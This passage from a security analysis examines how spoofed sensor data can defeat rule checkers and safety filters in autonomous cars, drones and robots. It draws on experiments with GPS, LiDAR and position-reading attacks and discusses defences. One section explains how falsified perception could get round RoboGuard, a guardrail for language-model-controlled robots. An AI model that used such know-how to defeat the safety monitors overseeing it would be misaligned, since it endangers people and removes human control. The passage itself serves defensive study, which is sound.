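The disagreement is mainly about how to interpret the missing tests, some of which were not run because they would be dangerous. Sato and colleagues limited the collision test with Autoware to 5 km/h to avoid damaging the site, and they worked only at night for safety. The low speed is therefore not evidence that the attack fails at higher speeds. It might still fail, because a faster car gives the spoofer less time and may have other sensors.

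An average success rate can also hide a serious weakness in one product. The 6.67% in the commercial tests came entirely from one car's failures with stop signs. An attacker who can rent the same model could try different patterns until one works, but someone who puts a sticker on a sign and waits for an unknown car would probably fail.

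## Whether a false state defeats any rule checker

If an attacker can falsify the state estimate, it may seem that no rule checker can protect the machine, however good its rules are. The argument has five premises:

1. The checker's verdict depends only on the proposed action and the state estimate.
2. Someone outside the machine can change the measurements behind the estimate.
3. The change can push the estimate across a rule's boundary in the direction the attacker wants.
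4. The false estimate lasts until the machine acts on it.
5. No check with independent evidence intervenes.

If all five hold, a checker that works exactly as specified will permit an action it should forbid, or forbid one it should permit.

Improving the rule does not help if an attacker can make two different states produce identical measurements. Suppose the rule forbids an action in state A, where an obstacle stands 25 m ahead, and permits it in state B, where the road is empty. If the attacker can make the measurements in state A identical to those in state B, the software computes the same estimate in both, and the checker gives the same verdict, which is wrong in one of them. The checker can avoid wrongly permitting the action in state A only by also forbidding it in state B, where it is harmless.

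The argument is therefore valid, but its premises are not true of every machine, rule and attack.

### Drones and no-fly zones

A no-fly rule is a simple test of the argument because it depends only on the drone's position. Manufacturers such as DJI program the zones into their drones, and the flight software checks the drone's GPS position against them. A false position can make the software allow a flight inside a zone or block one outside it. Lin Huang and Qing Yang, of the Chinese internet security company Qihoo 360, showed both errors at the DEF CON security conference in August 2015, according to eWeek's *Chinese Unicorn Team Hacks GPS at DefCon* (2015). GPS World's *Inexpensive hack spoofs GPS in smartphones, drones* identifies the drone as a DJI Phantom 3.

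In one video, false GPS signals placed a drone in Las Vegas, so it was wrongly allowed to fly inside a real no-fly zone in Beijing. In another, a drone in permitted airspace received a false position inside a no-fly zone, so it was wrongly denied flight and came down. eWeek writes that it "literally dropped out of the sky", but *Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) describes the result as a forced landing.

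Neither news report gives the number of trials, so the videos show only that both errors were possible on that model with the software it ran then. The fifth premise was also unusually easy to satisfy. Las Vegas is about 10,000 km from Beijing, and a drone that compared its new position with its last one could have rejected the jump. That comparison would not help a drone that received the false signal from startup, or one whose false position moved gradually.

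### What the checker uses and how far the estimate must move

A designer could challenge the first premise by giving the checker more than the current estimate, such as raw sensor data or a record of the last minute. The argument still holds if "state estimate" means everything the checker uses, but the attacker then has to imitate all of it, which randomised LiDAR timing, for example, makes harder.

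The evidence for the second premise is strong for satellite positions but much thinner for complete cars with several kinds of sensor, because of the practical barriers already described. An attacker can falsify some sensor, but to defeat a given rule, the attacker must be able to falsify the quantities that the rule uses.

Imprecise control does not always undermine the third premise, because many rules have only one threshold. At 60 km/h, the car in the earlier example is allowed to keep its speed if the nearest obstacle is more than about 28 m away. An attacker can wrongly gain this permission by making the car register any distance above that, or no obstacle at all.

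A safety margin of Δ metres protects against distance errors of up to Δ. If the checker requires 33 m instead of 28 m, moving an obstacle's estimated position from 25 m to 29 m no longer changes the verdict. No margin helps if an obstacle has vanished from the estimate, and every extra metre makes the car brake earlier in ordinary traffic.

### How long the false state has to last

Checkers typically repeat their test several times a second, so a brief error may do no harm. Suppose the car is travelling at 60 km/h when a stationary obstacle comes into view 40 m ahead. The car can travel another 12 m, which takes 0.7 s, before it has to start responding. If an attack hides the obstacle for half a second, the car can still stop in time. If the attack lasts a full second, the car hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h, even though the checker's last verdicts before the collision are all correct.

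In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) measured such effects on two simple controllers in a driving simulator. One applied the emergency brakes when the time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) fell below 1.2 s. The other was an adaptive cruise control that kept a gap of at least 1.8 s to the car ahead. The researchers changed the list of detected objects directly, without simulating the attack on the sensor.

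| False data | Result |
|---|---|
| Car ahead disappears for more than 0.4 s | Collision in 27.3% of highway runs |
| False obstacle appears | Emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs |
| Obstacle appears 20% further away than it is | Braking starts 0.5 s late on average on highways |
| Detections flicker from frame to frame | Repeated switching between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs |

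The collisions happened after the car ahead reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and restarted its hazard calculation, which delayed braking by 0.6 s on average. At 100 km/h, a car travels 17 m in that time.

Short errors were also enough to cause wrongful vetoes. In 72.6% of false emergency brakings, the false obstacle lasted less than 0.3 s. None of the false obstacles led to a collision, but in 38.7% of the affected runs the gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 s just after braking.

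Flickering matters most when the estimate is near a threshold. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, the emergency brake threshold of 1.2 s corresponds to 18 m. If the estimated distance alternates between 17.5 m and 18.5 m, the verdict changes every time, even if both values are close to the true distance. Braking was unstable most often when cars cut in from another lane, in 61.2% of runs.

The paper attributes these failures to the assumption that detection errors are rare, short and unrelated to one another. The controllers worked to specification. The exact percentages may be unreliable because the figures for normal driving are inconsistent. Emergency braking occurred in 6.1% of normal runs, but the lowest time to collision in any normal run was reportedly 1.6 s, well above the threshold that should trigger braking.

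Ganiuly and colleagues then tried three safeguards. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking reduced false braking by 63.7%. Limiting how quickly the braking command could change ended the oscillations in 78.5% of affected runs. Slowing the car when detections became unstable reduced highway collisions after a disappearance from 27.3% to 9.4%, and lengthened the average journey by 6.8%.

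The three-frame requirement could help an attacker trying to hide something. In the road tests at 60 km/h, if the misses are independent, the detector had roughly a one-in-five chance of finding the hidden pedestrian at least once between 30 and 20 m away, and less than a one-in-3,000 chance of finding them in three scans in a row. Ganiuly and colleagues report no collision rate for this safeguard alone, so their results do not show how large the effect would be.

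Requiring consecutive detections can delay braking even without an attacker. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a braking monitor that can react at once to a newly visible object but later requires several consecutive urgent scans. In simulations of crossing traffic, the monitor braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions (76%) and braked needlessly in 799 of 71,497 cases (1.1%). It performed much better when the car ahead braked, missing only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions.

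### What a safety proof guarantees

Some rule checkers come with a mathematical proof of safety. The proof remains valid under a sensor attack, but the attack can make one of the proof's assumptions false.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the source of the stopping-distance rule, has a proof by induction that a car following the rule will not hit the car ahead. The car starts at a safe distance. If the distance becomes unsafe, the car begins braking within its response time, hard enough to avoid a collision, and continues until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Each dangerous period therefore ends without a collision, and the same reasoning applies to the next one. The proof assumes that the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than a set limit.

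It also assumes that the car responds when the true distance becomes unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the property they prove "nominal safety", meaning the car makes safe decisions if its hardware and software work without error. They deal with sensing errors separately, by requiring at least two independent subsystems that can detect any object.

The target is one fatality per billion hours of driving. By a rough calculation, if two subsystems each fail in one hour out of 30,000 and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. An attacker who disables one subsystem removes most of this protection, leaving only the other, which fails once in 30,000 hours. An attack that affects both removes all of the protection. Failure rates from ordinary driving do not predict either kind of attack.

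A control barrier function expresses a safety rule as a number h, which is positive inside the permitted region, zero at its boundary and negative outside. For a drone approaching a straight fence, h can be its distance from the fence. A safety filter accepts a command only if

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now),

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. If a command fails this test, the filter replaces it with the closest one that passes. With γ = 0.2, a drone 5 m from the fence may come at most 1 m closer in the next step, then at most 0.8 m closer. After k steps, h is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative.

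If the estimated distance to the fence exceeds the true distance h by e, the filter keeps h + e from becoming negative. The filter enforces this inequality correctly, but the drone can still fly up to e metres past the fence while its estimated position stays inside.

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, tested this kind of filter on a real quadrotor. The drone had to stay inside a square 6 m wide while flying a course that came within 20 cm of the edges. The researchers then altered one of its position readings in four ways:

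| Change to the reading | Did the drone leave the square? |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2.5 m | Yes |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 m | No |
| Reduced to a quarter of its value | Yes |
| Shifted by 1.5 m | Yes |

Random noise pushes the estimate in both directions, so it is less effective than an error in a constant direction. In an earlier simulation with a larger square, a shift of only 0.5 m did not push the drone out of it either, because the filter left enough margin. The researchers introduced the false readings in software, so the experiment tests how the filter responds to a false state, not whether a spoofer could produce one from outside.

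RoboGuard (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*) applies a similar guarantee to robots controlled by a large language model, which can turn an instruction in ordinary language into a list of actions. It checks those actions against a graph of the places the robot can reach and the objects it has detected there.

A second language model, which does not receive the user's instructions, applies general rules such as "do not harm humans" to this graph. It produces specific constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never enter region 3". A conventional program checks the plan against these constraints and replaces it if it violates them. According to the paper's theorem, the resulting plan is always safe "as determined by the safety specifications", whatever plan the first model proposed.

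The theorem covers compliance with the constraints, but not whether they suit the true state. In one physical test, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The graph contained no person at first, so RoboGuard generated no constraint and let the robot explore. Once the robot detected someone and added them to the graph, RoboGuard produced a constraint that prevented the collision. If false sensor data had kept the person out of the graph, RoboGuard would not have produced that constraint.

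Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised description would cause safety failures, and that preventing them requires safeguards for perception. Their experiments used harmful instructions but did not tamper with the sensors. In simulation, RoboGuard reduced the execution of harmful plans from 92.3% to 2.3%, but this result can't be used to estimate how often it would fail with a false scene. It is unclear whether anyone has tested a language-model-controlled robot with falsified sensing as of 2026. Zhang, Luo and colleagues excluded vehicles controlled by foundation models, a class that includes large language models, from their review of sensor attacks.

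### When independent evidence intervenes

Designers can do more to make the fifth premise false than any of the others. A second source of evidence can expose a false state, but no check can detect one if the attacker falsifies every relevant reading consistently. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, worked out what a checker can still do between these extremes, when the software has to allow for a sensor that may be false but can't identify which one.

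Suppose an attacker can falsify one sensor, and all the machine's sensors measure its position directly and without noise.

| Position sensors | Positions consistent with the readings | What the checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any position | Cannot detect the attack |
| 2 | At most two | Allow only actions that are safe at both |
| 3 or more | The true one only | Apply the rule normally |

With two sensors, the checker can block a wrongful permission without identifying which sensor is false. If one reading places a drone 1 m from a fence and the other places it 4 m away, the checker uses the 1 m reading for movements towards the fence. The drone may then have to stay further from the fence than necessary, which is a wrongful veto.

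For a larger system, the researchers proved that a filter can keep a machine safe without recovering its whole state, if the quantity in the rule is the same in every state consistent with the readings, both now and as the machine moves. If an attacker makes a drone's horizontal position ambiguous but cannot affect the estimate of its height, the filter can still enforce a maximum height but may not be able to enforce a horizontal fence.

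*Secure Safety Filter* applies this approach to a drone. The filter used eight readings, with two copies of the drone's position and speed along each of two axes. It left out each reading in turn, estimated the drone's possible states from the other seven, and kept every result consistent within normal measurement noise. A command had to satisfy the barrier condition for all of these states. With the filter on, the drone stayed inside the square under all four kinds of false data. It flew more cautiously near one side when the reading was shifted.

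That guarantee allows for only one false reading. A GPS spoofer would normally falsify position along both axes and could affect two receivers at once, as happened on the yacht *White Rose*. In the experiment, the second set of readings was a software copy of the first, so it did not show whether two real receivers would provide independent evidence.

The possible states can also require contradictory actions. If one state places the drone 1 m beyond the left-hand fence and the other places it 1 m beyond the right-hand fence, no command can satisfy both, because the drone would have to move right and left at once. Tan, Sundar and colleagues made the drone switch to a zero-speed command whenever the filter had no solution, a case their theorem does not cover.

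The five-premise argument therefore applies only when the attacker can falsify enough of the evidence for a particular quantity and the checker does not already restrict the machine to actions that are safe in every state that remains possible.

### Four rules compared

How vulnerable a checker is depends on which quantities its rules use. Consider four simple rules:

- **Stopping distance:** A car may keep its speed only if it can stop before the nearest obstacle.
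- **No-fly zone:** A drone may not enter an area marked on its map.
- **Speed near people:** A warehouse robot may not exceed 0.5 m/s within 3 m of a person.
- **Motor torque:** A robot arm's motor may not exert more than 5 newton-metres (N·m).

The table shows the direct effect of each kind of false state, assuming no other check intervenes.

| False state | Stopping distance | No-fly zone | Speed near people | Motor torque |
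|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacle or person hidden | Wrongful permission | None | Wrongful permission if a person is hidden | None |
| False obstacle or phantom | Wrongful veto | None | Wrongful veto if it looks like a person | None |
| Camera blinded | Permission if software assumes a clear road | None | Permission if software assumes nobody is there | None |
| False position on the map | Usually none | Either error | Usually none | None |
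| Own speed too low | Wrongful permission | Possible if position depends on inertial sensors | Wrongful permission | None |
| False motor current | None | None | None | Either error |

The rule about people has the most ways to fail. It requires the software to detect an object, recognise it as a person, measure its distance and know the robot's own speed. An attacker who falsifies any one of these can make the checker allow an action it should block. For example, if the software labels a person as a crate, the robot may pass at full speed even though it measured the person's position correctly.

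The stopping-distance rule does not depend on what the obstacle is, so a wrong label matters less as long as the software still treats the object as an obstacle. A no-fly rule depends entirely on position. If a drone checks for no-fly zones using only GPS, its other sensors do not protect that check from a spoofed position.

The torque limit depends least on the outside world. In a common type of electric motor, torque is roughly proportional to current, so

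torque = k × current.

If the motor's torque constant k is 0.1 N·m per ampere, a 5 N·m torque limit corresponds to a 50 A current limit. False obstacles, hidden people and false GPS signals do not change this calculation. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to interfere with the current sensor or its wiring. If the sensor read 20% too low, the checker would allow 62.5 A, or 6.25 N·m. A motor that physically cannot exceed 5 N·m avoids this weakness because its limit requires no measurement.

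A torque limit guarantees little about what happens around the machine. At the end of a half-metre arm, a torque of 5 N·m produces a steady push of 10 newtons, about the weight of a one-litre bottle of water. A moving arm can hit someone much harder, because the force of an impact also depends on the arm's speed and mass. Any torque limit that let a car climb a hill would also let it hit a pedestrian at a dangerous speed.

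A fixed speed limit falls between these cases because the checker needs the machine's own speed to enforce it, but no information about people or obstacles. A car limited to 20 km/h can stop in about 5 m with the braking and response time of the earlier example, and has one-ninth of its kinetic energy at 60 km/h. A hidden obstacle can still cause a collision, but a less severe one. If the limit changes with the car's location on a map or with the presence of people, the checker again depends on information about the outside world.

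### Stopping when in doubt

A common reply to this argument is that a machine should stop whenever its sensors disagree or its estimate looks doubtful. Stopping can keep the checker from wrongly permitting an action. Slowing down, a milder response, prevented about two-thirds of the highway collisions in the controller tests. But Ganiuly and colleagues say control rules alone cannot fully compensate for obstacles that stay hidden for a long time.

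A rule for handling doubtful sensor data helps only if the system detects a reason for doubt. A gradual GPS attack kept a yacht's displayed position plausible while the yacht left its course, and consistent false data can leave every residual, the difference between measured and expected values, unchanged. A rule that stops the vehicle for doubtful obstacles also has no effect when the software detects no obstacle, as in the collision Sato and colleagues staged with an inflatable car.

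A machine can also start trusting a sensor again too soon. Noh and colleagues studied how four consumer drones respond to GPS errors. Two DJI models hovered without GPS when they lost the signal and went back to using GPS when a signal returned. A Parrot Bebop 2 also hovered, but then resumed its automatic flight. A 3DR Solo hovered after its GPS and inertial sensors repeatedly disagreed, and did not return to GPS automatically.

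The manufacturers had designed this recovery for places with poor reception, such as streets between tall buildings, where a returning signal is usually genuine. During an attack, the returning signal may be the false one. In field experiments and simulations, the researchers moved all four drones in directions they chose. A returning signal is therefore not enough to justify ending a stop. The machine also needs evidence that the signal is authentic, or agreement with a sensor that the attacker has not affected.

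An attacker can easily halt a machine that stops when its data is in doubt. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) describes a case study in which false LiDAR data made Baidu's Apollo software brake from 43 km/h to a standstill in one second. *Spatial-Temporal Anomaly Detection for Sensor Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) mentions two case studies, one of a car made to brake and one of a car kept stationary. In Sato and colleagues' test with a false wall, the vehicle stayed still throughout the attack.

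An unnecessary stop may only waste time for a delivery robot on a pavement, but stopping a car in fast traffic or on a railway crossing can itself create danger. For safety reasons, Yahia and colleagues left the risk of rear-end collisions at highway speeds to future road tests. Lowering the threshold for doubt makes hidden obstacles less dangerous but unnecessary stops easier to cause.

An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of a car parking at the roadside. A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air. A multirotor can hover, but it relies on the state estimate to do so, and a false speed makes it drift, as in the optical-flow attack. Hovering without GPS avoids a false satellite position, but the drone still depends on its other sensors, and its battery limits how long it can wait.

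Landing ends the flight, but to land, the drone needs to know its height and whether the ground below is clear. If it lands whenever its GPS data are doubtful, an attacker can also control when the flight ends, and so roughly where. The attacker could bring it down over a road, a crowd or open water without making the false position convincing.
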